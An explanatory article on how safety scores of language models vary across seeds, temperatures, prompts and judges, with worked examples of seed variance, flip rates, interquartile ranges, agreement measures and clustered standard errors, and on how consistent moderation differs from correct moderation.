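# Variation in AI safety scores across seeds and prompts, and what it says about consistent moderation

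## What a safety score is and how its spread is measured

A safety score is a number that summarises how a language model responds to a set of test requests. In the simplest case, it is the share of responses that a judge labels safe. Some tests instead grade each response on a scale and average the grades. With these scores, higher means safer, but many papers report the share of harmful responses, where lower means safer. Developers report safety scores for new models, and researchers use them to show that a change in training made a model safer. Scores often come with a measure of spread, such as "± 2", an error bar or a box in a chart. The variation it captures depends on what the testers varied and what they held fixed.

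### From one request to a score

*HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, quotes a request from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to write an email that will persuade a named woman to click on a link. A test request like this is a *prompt*, and a set of prompts is a *benchmark*. The tester sends the prompt to the model, which builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often. The *seed* is the number that starts the random sampling. The same prompt may lead to a refusal with one seed and a phishing email with another. A *judge*, which can be another language model, a classifier or a person,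 then labels the response safe or unsafe. A *run* is one pass through the whole benchmark, normally with one seed, and its score is the share of responses labeled safe.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model responded to every prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. A judge model sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers (some information, with caveats) and full answers. Turning these labels into a single safety score requires deciding whether a partial answer counts as safe. Kaiyom and colleagues averaged the ratings of two judge models for four of their five benchmarks, then averaged the five benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark of 100 blunt requests therefore counts as much toward their overall score as one of 58,492 questions about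 social bias.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It describes a test protocol as a series of decisions: which items to include, how to format the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. The guidance covers capability tests and not refusal tests, but a safety score depends on the same decisions.

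The prompts in a benchmark are a few of the many that its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from an infinite, unseen population of questions. He splits the score on each question into the average the model would get if it answered that question repeatedly, and a random remainder that changes from one answer to the next. In a test that labels answers safe or unsafe, that average is the *per-prompt safe rate*, the probability that a model answers a given prompt safely. Testers estimate it by repeating the prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from drawing different questions "data noise" and the variation between answers to the same question "prediction noise". Data noise matters only to someone who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark's questions. NIST, the US standards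 agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

A tester also chooses the wording and can ask for the phishing email bluntly, politely or with a spelling mistake. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement, notes that changing the prompt format can change the response even at temperature 0.

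Setting the temperature to 0 to remove chance from a test also changes the behaviour being tested. If a model's first token decides between answering and refusing, a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time at the ordinary setting will always be refused at 0, and one that it refuses 40% of the time will never be. In Miller's example, with true/false questions whose averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this rounding triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical text. Larsen compared the five responses to each prompt at that setting and found that all five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The responses probably differ because graphics chips do not always round their arithmetic in the same way.

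The judge also adds variation. For 154 prompts, Qwen's five responses were identical, but Larsen's judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. Changing the judge's instructions can also change the score a lot. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions to one judge model, and the harmful-response rate measured for the model DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

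### Five prompts in four runs

Suppose a tester sends each of five prompts to a model four times, with a new seed each time, and keeps the wording, temperature and judge fixed. The labels in this table are made up.

| Prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Per-prompt safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | safe | safe | safe | 100% |
| B | safe | safe | safe | safe | 100% |
| C | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | 50% |
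| D | unsafe | safe | safe | safe | 75% |
| E | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | 0% |
| **Run score** | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | mean 65% |

Each run score summarises a column, and each per-prompt safe rate summarises a row. The four run scores average 65%. Their *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a run from that average, is 10 percentage points. The runs are 5, 5, 15 and 5 points from the average, and the squares of these distances add up to 300. Dividing by three, one less than the number of runs, gives 100, whose square root is 10. The *seed standard error* is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 10/√4 = 5 points.

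The five safe rates in the right-hand column vary much more. From lowest to highest, they are 0, 50, 75, 100 and 100%. The *interquartile range* (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a set of scores. Here those are 50% and 100%, so the IQR is 50 points. This IQR is one measure of *dispersion across prompts*, or how much the safe rate differs from one prompt to another. The four run scores also have an IQR, which is 5 points under the usual interpolation rule. If a paper reports an IQR without naming the set of scores, readers can't tell which one it means, and in this example the two differ tenfold.

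The table also gives a *flip rate*, the share of prompts that get at least two different labels over a stated number of repeats. Prompts C and D flip, so the rate is 40% over four repeats. The rate tends to rise with more repeats or more labels, because both give the labels more chances to differ. With 20 responses per prompt and three labels, Larsen found that 24.9% of prompts flipped. With two labels, the rate was 17.8% when partial answers were treated as compliance and 11.4% when they were treated as refusals.

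People often confuse standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval. The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ, so it would probably stay near 10 points if the tester made twelve more runs. The standard error measures how far the average of the runs tends to lie from the average that endless runs would give. With the twelve extra runs, sixteen in total, it would fall to about 2.5 points. A *confidence interval* is a range calculated from the standard error so that, over many tests, about 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true value. The usual formula, which Miller gives for large benchmarks, is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives 55% to 75%, but with only four runs a multiplier of about 3.2 is more appropriate and widens the range to 49% to 81%.

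Both ranges concern the model's average on these five prompts. To generalize to similar prompts, the tester has to start from the right-hand column. Its standard deviation is 42 points, so the standard error over five prompts is 19 points. Adding 1.96 standard errors to the average gives an upper limit of 102%, which is above the maximum possible safety score. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against such intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. Treating all 20 labels as independent would shrink the standard error to 11 points, but Miller rules that out because several answers to the same question are not independent.

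Published safety scores report spread in different ways. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives the standard deviation of safety rates over five seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) plots a band from the lowest to the highest of five repeated measurements, and NIST uses box plots with quartiles calculated across questions. A conference checklist accompanying *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) requires authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and what source of variation it captures. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) warns that its measure of variation across runs "is not a confidence interval" and that a single seed cannot provide one.

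### Consistent moderation and correct moderation

In these tests, moderation is the model's decision to answer or refuse a request. People who call moderation consistent may mean any of three properties.

*Repeatability* means that the same prompt gets the same decision each time. If a chatbot tells a parent which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, it also answers when the parent pastes in the identical question a day later. *Wording robustness* means that a reworded request gets the same decision as the original, so the parent also gets an answer when asking which cleaning products should never go in one bucket. *Even treatment* means that requests the policy treats alike get the same decision across topics, users and languages, so a parent who asks in Swahili gets an answer if a parent who asks in English does.

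A tester measures seed spread by changing the seed and prompt spread by changing the wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which uses survey-type questions, computes one spread over 10 seeds with the wording fixed and another over 30 wordings at temperature 0. If refusals leave fewer than two valid responses, it treats the seed spread as undefined rather than zero, so that repeated refusals are not mistaken for perfect stability. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of judge models, compares a judge's agreement with itself across two wordings to its agreement with itself on the identical prompt, so that random sampling does not inflate the apparent effect of wording.

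Testing whether a model treats groups evenly requires matched requests. BBQ, the bias benchmark in HELM Safety, fills one template with different social groups. In an example from Kaiyom and colleagues, a Christian and a Muslim both run from an explosion, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb, though the story gives no grounds for naming either. A model that named the Muslim in every run and under every paraphrase would be repeatable and robust to wording, but it would treat the two groups unevenly.

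*Correctness* is separate from consistency and means that the decision is the one the policy requires. A chatbot that refuses the question about cleaners every day, in every wording and every language, is consistent in all three senses but wrong each time. XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, has a real example in a question about how to "kill" a Docker process, which means to stop a piece of software. Stanford AIMS Lab illustrates the same distinction with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. In the table above, prompts A and E are equally repeatable, but the model fails on E in every run. Repeating the test will not reveal such an error if the judge makes the same error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) therefore treats the judge's correctness as a question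 of validity, which needs outside evidence such as human labels.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) list consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, and safety as separate dimensions.

### Two readings of a small spread

Messing observes that current practice is, at best, to report confidence intervals for repeated sampling at identical settings. When these intervals are narrow, people draw two conclusions that go beyond what the intervals show.

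A small spread in scores does not show that moderation is consistent. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning rather than safety, reported that the scores of eight models barely moved across 20 seeded draws of the test data, and cited this as confirmation that the benchmark "captures consistent model behavior". That is reasonable as a statement about average accuracy, but a stable average would not show that a model treats each prompt consistently. In the table, runs 1 and 2 both score 60%, even though the labels for prompts C and D are swapped.

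Another inference from a small spread is that small gaps between models are real, so a model with a slightly higher score is in fact safer. *From Detection to Refusal* reports standard deviations of at most 3.6 points over five seeds for its modified models and concludes that the gain in safety is "genuine and repeatable". The gains there are far larger than the variation between seeds, so the evidence for them is stronger than it would be for a lead of a point or two. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) considers smaller gaps. For models with their safety training intact, the typical distance from a ten-run reference score fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. The paper concludes that ten runs are enough for the comparisons its tool is built to make, where the differences are 5 to 20 points. The runs compared with the reference score are drawn from the same ten that produced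 it, so the 0.9 points measure how far the score has settled over reruns of one test. A paired comparison, which takes the difference between two models on each prompt they share, measures the gap directly.

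## What low spread does and does not say about consistency

The seed spread of a safety score depends partly on repeatability, since a model that always makes the same decision on the same prompt has no seed spread. But the spread also depends on the score itself, the number of prompts and the number of runs, so a tester can get a smaller spread without changing how the model behaves.

### Where seed spread comes from

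Let n be the number of prompts and pᵢ the safe rate on prompt i. In a single run, a safe response is labeled 1 and an unsafe one 0. Over many runs, the label for prompt i averages pᵢ. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A prompt that always gets the same label has zero variance, and a prompt with a safe rate of 50% has the maximum variance, 0.25.

The run score is the sum of the n labels divided by n. If the software samples each response independently, the variances of the labels add up, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². This gives

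seed variance of a run score = mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / n

and its square root is the seed standard deviation. Wang derives the same formula and notes that it holds for seeds that control sampling but not for seeds that control training. A new training seed produces a different model, whose answers to many prompts can shift together, so the variances no longer simply add up.

Now let m be the mean of the safe rates, which is the score the model would average over endless runs. The seed term, mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], equals m minus the mean of pᵢ². The variance of the safe rates across prompts equals the mean of pᵢ² minus m². When the two are added, the squares cancel:

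m(1 − m) = mean[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] + variance of pᵢ

The left side depends only on the score, so at a fixed score, less seed noise always means more dispersion across prompts. For the five prompts in the previous section's table, the two terms are 0.0875 and 0.14, which add up to 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.

This identity explains why temperature 0 tripled the variance between questions in Miller's true/false example. The mean there is 1/2, so the two terms add up to 1/4. The seed term falls from 1/6 at the ordinary temperature to zero at temperature 0, so the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example from Miller, the questions' averages lie between 1/3 and 1. Most of them round up at temperature 0, so the score also rises, from 67% to 75%.

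Wang found a similar shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the noise came from differences between answers to the same question at temperature 0.8, and from differences between questions at 0.2. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

### Four models on the same test

Suppose four models take a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. Model A has a 90% chance of responding safely to each. Model B always responds safely to 360 and never to the other 40. Model C complies with every request. Model D always responds safely to 320 and has a 50% chance of responding safely to each of the other 80.

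| Model | Score | Seed standard deviation | Standard deviation of safe rates across prompts | Flip rate over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.5 points | 0 points | 41% |
| B | 90% | 0 points | 30 points | 0% |
| C | 0% | 0 points | 0 points | 0% |
| D | 90% | 1.1 points | 20 points | 19% |

A, B and D have the same score, so the two variance terms add up to 0.09 for each. A's variance is all seed noise, B's is all dispersion across prompts, and D's is 0.05 seed noise and 0.04 dispersion. Dividing the seed term by 400 and taking the square root gives the standard deviations in the table. Each of A's prompts has a 90% safe rate, so it gets five identical labels with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59%, and the other 41% of prompts flip. Each of D's 80 uncertain prompts flips with probability 94%, so 19% of all prompts flip for D.

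Of the three models that score 90%, B has the smallest seed spread and the largest differences between prompts. At that score, a seed spread of zero means that the model fails on the same 10% of prompts every time. If those 40 prompts are the only ones in Swahili, B fails every Swahili speaker and no English speaker, and rerunning the test will not change a single label. A small seed spread can therefore coexist with very uneven treatment. If the spread is exactly zero and the score is strictly between 0 and 100%, the model must be handling some prompts differently from others.

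B's repeatability still has practical value. If someone sends each harmful request to A five times, 41% of the requests get at least one unsafe response, and with twenty tries 88% do. With B, the figure stays at 10% regardless of the number of tries.

C has no spread of any kind. It is repeatable and treats all 400 requests alike, but it fails on every one. A model that refused every request would also have no spread.

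*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a related point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one, like B, always fails on the same tasks and the other, like A, fails at random.

There are real cases of repeated failure as well. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents several times on each task and counted the different sequences of actions they took. Agents were right on 82–87% of tasks when they took at most two different sequences, and on 41–65% when they took four or more. But on hard tasks the relationship reversed. Of 61 combinations of a hard task and a model that behaved consistently, automatic matching marked 52 as wrong. The paper treats about 70% of these as true cases of an agent committing to a wrong answer.

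*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) also found that agents can repeat a failing plan. In a test of airline customer service, the small model Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of 50 tasks in every run and solved only one in every run. For this model, agreement between runs predicted success worse than chance would. Failed runs resembled each other much less than successful runs did, and the paper does not claim that repeating a failing plan explains every such failure. It concludes that agreement is ambiguous unless the tester also looks at the outcome.

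*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows the opposite case, a stable score with unstable decisions. Over five runs, the model GLM-5.1 averaged 67.28 out of 100 on the quality index, with a standard deviation of 0.94 points. The test has 32 combinations of a task and a simulated user. The agent passed the formal checks on 15 of them in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. That is half of the test, although *AgentLens* describes the variation as concentrated in "a small set of unstable points". The index also includes components other than the pass/fail checks, so the formula for yes/no scores does not apply to it directly.

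Most real models probably lie somewhere between A and B. Wang found that a U-shaped curve, the Beta(m, 1 − m) distribution, fits the accuracies on individual questions well. Under this curve, most questions have an accuracy close to 0 or 100%, and half of the total m(1 − m) comes from seed noise and half from differences between questions. At a score of 90% on 400 prompts, the seed standard deviation would be 1.1 points, about the same as D's. Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, so safety tests may behave differently.

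### Scores near 0 or 100%

The identity also limits spread. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed m(1 − m), which approaches zero as the score approaches 0 or 100%. A very high score therefore leaves little room for variation of either kind, which is known as a *ceiling effect*.

| Score | Largest possible seed standard deviation on 400 prompts | Largest possible standard deviation of safe rates across prompts |
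|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 points | 50 points |
| 90% | 1.5 points | 30 points |
| 95% | 1.1 points | 22 points |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 10 points |

The same limits apply to the mirrored scores of 10%, 5% and 1%. Suppose a developer retrains model A so that its safe rate rises from 90% to 99% on every prompt. The seed standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.5 points, but this drop adds no information beyond the score, because the remaining unsafe responses are still as random as they can be. Over twenty repeats, 18% of the prompts would still flip between safe and unsafe.

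This matters for safety tests because current models often score high on them. Messing analysed a sample from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in which judges rated 94% of the items safe. The variance was concentrated in the borderline 6%. A small spread in such a test mostly reflects the large number of easy items.

High scores also make it hard to learn anything from differences in consistency. On easy tasks in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, accuracy was 16.5 points higher for Gemini and 11.2 points higher for Llama when they behaved consistently. The difference was close to zero for Claude, whose accuracy was above 90% either way, leaving little room for a gap.

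### How the size of the test changes the figures

The seed standard deviation helps predict how far a rerun of the same test is likely to land from the model's average. But it shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so it cannot be compared across benchmarks. Model A has the same 90% safe rate on every prompt in three tests, yet its standard deviation is 3 points on the test with 100 prompts, 1.5 on the one with 400 and about 0.5 on the one with 4,000.

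The seed standard error also shrinks with the number of runs. On 400 prompts, A's falls from 0.7 points with five runs to 0.3 with twenty. So a model reported with "± 0.3" after twenty runs is not necessarily more consistent than one with "± 0.7" after five.

Running the same prompts more times also cannot show how the model would do on other prompts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent on 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The standard error was 2.0 points when they counted only random variation between runs, and 7.3 points when they also treated the 20 tasks as a sample. With 100 runs per task, the uncertainty from having only 20 tasks remained. Their model assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a common population, and they warn that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative selection.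 In Miller's example with questions evenly spread in difficulty, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and collecting six cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

Averaging can hide a lot of instability in real safety data too. Messing had judge models label 141 responses repeatedly. Noise between repeats made up a large part of the variation in single labels but less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall average. The noise also differed about thirtyfold between hazard categories, and was lowest for specialised advice and highest for sex crimes. It came from the judges, since the responses stayed the same, but averaging hides a model's own instability in the same way.

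The flip rate, by contrast, rises with the number of repeats. For model A it is 18% with two repeats, 41% with five, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. With endless repeats, it would reach 100%, as it would for any model whose safe rates are all strictly between 0 and 100%. Model D's flip rate rises from 10% with two repeats to 19% with five and then levels off at 20%, because only 80 of its 400 prompts can flip.

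The number of repeats can even change which of two models looks more stable, so a flip rate reported without it is close to meaningless. If a model has a 98% safe rate on every prompt, 10% of its prompts flip over five repeats, about half of D's rate. Over twenty repeats, 33% flip, and D looks steadier. Larsen's flip rate of 24.9% comes from 20 responses per prompt at several temperatures, so it is not comparable with a rate from five repeats at one temperature.

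### How well a few seeds measure the spread

So far the spreads have been exact, because the models are imaginary and their safe rates are known. A real tester has to estimate the standard deviation from a few run scores, and such estimates are very imprecise. If run scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation depends only on the estimate and the number of runs:

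| Number of runs | Lower end of the interval | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 × the estimate | 6.3 × the estimate |
| 5 | 0.6 × the estimate | 2.9 × the estimate |
| 10 | 0.7 × the estimate | 1.8 × the estimate |
| 20 | 0.8 × the estimate | 1.5 × the estimate |

With five seeds, a reported standard deviation of 0.5 points is therefore compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 1.4 points. For the 0.94 points reported in *AgentLens*, the true value could be from about 0.6 to 2.7. For model A, whose true value is 1.5, five runs would give an estimate between 0.5 and 2.5 points in 95 of 100 tests. Some testers would conclude that A is very stable and others that it is erratic, depending on which five seeds they used.

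Comparing the spreads of two models is harder still. With five seeds each, one estimate has to be about 3.1 times the other before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level, so spreads of 0.6 points for one model and 1.5 for another do not show that the first is more stable. The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation for a few hundred prompts and a moderate score, but it is less reliable with few prompts or a score very close to 0 or 100%.

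The same responses allow a much better estimate than comparing the five run scores. A tester can calculate the variance of the five labels on each prompt (dividing by four, one less than the number of repeats), average these variances over all prompts, and divide by the number of prompts. This is the formula for the seed variance, with estimates in place of the true safe rates. Wang simulated both methods on 100 questions with five answers each, where every answer had a 50% chance of being right. The estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the one from individual questions. A safe rate of exactly 50% favours the second method, but for model A the estimate from run scores would still have about 130 times the variance. A tester who used the individual labels would usually estimate the standard deviation to within 0.1 points of the true 1.5.

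This calculation requires no extra runs, but the tester has to keep the label of each response. A reader who has only the five run scores can't do it.

### The interquartile range and yes/no labels

The IQR works well for graded ratings spread over a scale, or for run scores with one or two outliers that would distort a standard deviation. It works badly for yes/no labels. If a tester runs a benchmark once and codes each safe response as 100 and each unsafe one as 0, the IQR across prompts can only be 0 or 100 points, except for interpolation at the boundary. When more than 75% of responses are safe, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 100, so the IQR is zero. A model's score could therefore rise from 76% to 99% without changing its IQR.

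Repeating the prompts to estimate safe rates does not solve the problem, because the true IQR of the safe rates is zero for A, B and D. This is accurate for A, whose safe rates are all equal. But B's 40 failures and D's 80 uncertain prompts, which matter most in a safety test, all lie below the 25th percentile, where they do not affect the IQR.

Measured values can be even more misleading. Suppose a tester runs each model five times and calculates the IQR of the five-run averages. B and D still get zero, but A gets 20 points. About 59% of A's prompts receive five safe labels out of five and 33% receive four, so the 75th percentile is 100% and the 25th is 80%. A now appears to be the only one of the three models that treats prompts differently, although it is the only one that treats them all the same. With twenty runs, A's IQR would still be about 10 points.

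Milletarì and Kundu explain that tasks with identical true success rates can have different observed rates after a limited number of attempts. This noise also inflates the standard deviation across prompts. For model A, the five-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 13 points, all of it noise. Unlike the IQR, the variance has a simple correction. The tester calculates the variance of the labels on each prompt, averages it across prompts, divides by the number of repeats, and subtracts the result from the observed variance of the averages. This leaves approximately zero for A and approximately the true 20 points for D. The corrected figure is a good measure of how much the safe rate differs between prompts.

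### Better measures of repeatability

The most direct measure of consistency is the chance that two responses to the same prompt get different labels. For a prompt with safe rate pᵢ, this chance is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so its average over prompts is twice the seed term in the identity. The average is 18% for A, 10% for D and zero for B and C. Its expected value does not depend on the number of prompts or repeats, although more of either makes the estimate more precise.

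A reader can recover this figure from a published seed standard deviation by squaring it and multiplying by twice the number of prompts. For A that is 0.015² × 800 = 0.18. A seed standard deviation therefore gives information about repeatability if the number of prompts is known, but any uncertainty in the standard deviation carries over to the result. If D's standard deviation of 1.1 points came from five seeds, the chance of disagreement could be anything from about 4% to 18%, the maximum that a score of 90% allows.

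The "outcome consistency" measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* contains the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the task's observed success rate. With true rates, it would be 0.64 for A, 0.80 for D, and the maximum of 1 for B and C. With only a few repeats, the measure tends to be too high because small samples tend to understate variation. With five repeats, A would average 0.71.

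None of these measures adjusts for the ceiling effect. If a model is safe 99% of the time, two of its responses will usually agree even if the failures are completely random. *Agreement corrected for chance* compares the observed agreement with what would occur if every prompt had the same safe rate:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At a score of 90%, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A's responses agree 82% of the time, so its corrected agreement is zero. D's agree 90% of the time, for a corrected agreement of 0.44, and B's corrected agreement is 1. By the variance identity, corrected agreement equals the variance of the safe rates divided by m(1 − m).

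*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses this kind of ratio for agents. It runs each task five times, divides the variance between tasks by the total variance, and treats the result as the share of the variance that is signal. That makes sense for a capability test, which should detect differences in difficulty between tasks. But in a benchmark of requests that the policy says to refuse, differences between prompts are a defect in the model. B's ratio of 1 means that its failures are predictable, which helps anyone trying to fix or exploit them.

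Corrected agreement also has a weakness at extreme scores. For C it is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. For a model that is safe 99% of the time on every prompt, it is zero even though two responses agree 98% of the time. It is best reported next to the plain rate of disagreement, so readers can tell rare random failures from frequent ones.

The share of prompts with a safe rate near 50% shows whether instability is slight and spread across all prompts or concentrated in a few whose outcome is close to a coin toss. That share is 20% for D and zero for A. Estimating it takes more repeats than the other measures do. Suppose a tester counts every prompt with an observed rate between 40% and 60%. With five repeats, the tester would find about 50 of D's 80 coin-toss prompts, but would also wrongly count about 32 prompts for A. With twenty repeats, the count would be about 59 for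 D and almost always zero for A.

A developer concerned about repeated attempts can use *pass^k*, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculated it from ten runs of 500 tasks as a pessimistic bound on what an agent can do. Applied to safety, it is the chance that a model responds safely k times in a row. For five attempts, that chance is 59% for A, 90% for B, 0% for C and 81% for D.

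Milletarì and Kundu show that raising each prompt's observed safe rate to the power k overestimates the chance that all k responses are safe. After five runs of model A, this method would give about 70% on average, when the true value is 59%. They recommend instead taking every possible group of k responses from the repeats and calculating the share of groups in which all the responses are safe. For a prompt with 18 safe responses out of 20 and k = 5, this gives 55%, compared with 59% from the simpler method.

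Measures of success over repeated attempts can also add information to an average. Further training with reinforcement learning raised Qwen-3.8-27b's average success rate on a set of business tasks, but the probability of at least one success in twenty attempts barely changed. Most of the gain probably came from the model becoming more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do.

Prompts that always get the same label are a problem for every measure based on repeats. The estimated variance for such a prompt is zero, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that this does not prove that the true rate is 0 or 100%. A model with a 45% chance of an unsafe response would still give five safe responses in a row about 5% of the time. Twenty in a row is stronger evidence, but a model with a 14% chance of an unsafe response would still produce that result about 5% of the time. Neither five nor twenty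 repeats are enough to call a refusal dependable when the request could have very serious consequences, such as one for help with a weapon.

A developer also needs to know which decision the model repeats. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. Prompts can be sorted the same way by whether the response is safe. Over five runs, A would be safe every time on about 59% of prompts and have mixed results on 41%. B would be safe every time on 90% and unsafe every time on 10%, while C would be unsafe every time on all prompts. D would be safe every time on about 81%, have mixed results on 19% and be unsafe every time on fewer than 1%. This sorting separates B from C, which the flip rate cannot do, and shows a developer which prompts to examine first.

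## When a gap between two safety scores is real

Suppose a benchmark contains 400 harmful requests, and model X responds safely to 97% of them and model Y to 98%. Y's lead could mean that Y is safer on these 400 requests, or that it is safer on similar requests in general. The second claim has a larger margin of error, and running more seeds removes only part of that error.

### These prompts or requests like these

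When a claim covers only the 400 prompts tested, the error to consider is seed noise, which the tester can reduce as far as they like with more runs. A claim about similar requests in general is also subject to error from the choice of prompts, because another 400 could by chance include more requests that X gets wrong.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model always succeeds on half of the problems and always fails on the rest. Like model B in the previous section, this model has no seed noise. But if the test has 400 problems, its score of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 points as an estimate of its score on new problems.

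Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the difference on real data. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each, at a temperature of 0.3. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6%. The 95% interval for that score was 4.1 points wide for those 99 problems and 18.2 points wide for the wider population of similar problems. Treating all 495 answers as independent gave a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for the first and too narrow for the second. In simulated tests resembling three of the models, intervals based only on noise between runs contained the average for the 99 problems 91–95% of the time, close to the intended 95%, but contained the average for the wider population only 12–48% of the time.

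Researchers disagree about whether to estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of questions or on all possible questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, argues for the average over all possible questions, because a conclusion about a model's skill should hold on a new test of the same difficulty. Ye considers the fixed set the right target for reporting results on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also estimates accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, so it does not need to assume that the questions are independent draws from a population.

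The weak point of Miller's approach is the assumption that test prompts are a random sample of everything users might ask. In practice, people write or collect the harmful requests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own problems were not a random sample either, because they used the most recent ones on a coding website. They call it an idealisation to treat these problems as a sample from a wider population, and they report intervals with and without that assumption.

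The choice should depend on the claim being made. A developer who has patched a model after finding 400 failures may only want to know whether the patch works on those 400, and an auditor may have a closed list of requests that a model must refuse. The fixed set is the right target in both cases. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs a result that extends beyond the benchmark, since the customers will send different prompts. An unqualified claim that Y is safer than X usually also extends beyond the benchmark. The wider interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were drawn, so it understates the uncertainty if the collection is unrepresentative.

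### Miller's formulas for a single score

Let sᵢ be the score on prompt i, s̄ the average score and n the number of prompts. Miller estimates the standard error of the average as

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

For yes/no labels this is very close to √[s̄(1 − s̄)/n], which gives 0.85 points for X and 0.70 for Y. One run is enough to calculate it, because the labels in a single run already vary with both the prompt and the seed. This is the error for the wider population, and it overstates the error for the fixed set.

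The formula assumes that each prompt is a separate draw. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related prompts, such as several wordings of one harmful request or one question in ten languages. A model that fails on one prompt in a group is then more likely to fail on the others, and the group provides less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller corrects for this with a *clustered standard error*:

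SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same group. If scores within groups are unrelated, the products tend to cancel out and the correction is close to zero. If scores within a group always agree, each group counts as one observation. If X and Y's benchmark consisted of 100 requests in four wordings each, and all four wordings always got the same label, the standard errors would double.

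Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic's models on three tests of reading and mathematics:

| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and its clustered error is more than three times the ordinary one. These are capability tests, so the ratios may not carry over to safety benchmarks, but a benchmark built from templates or paraphrases also contains groups of related items. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that clustered errors are too small when there are few groups, and that some benchmarks take their problems from only two to ten sources.

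Repeating each prompt K times reduces the part of the error that comes from sampling the responses:

SE² = (variance of the true safe rates + average seed variance / K) / n

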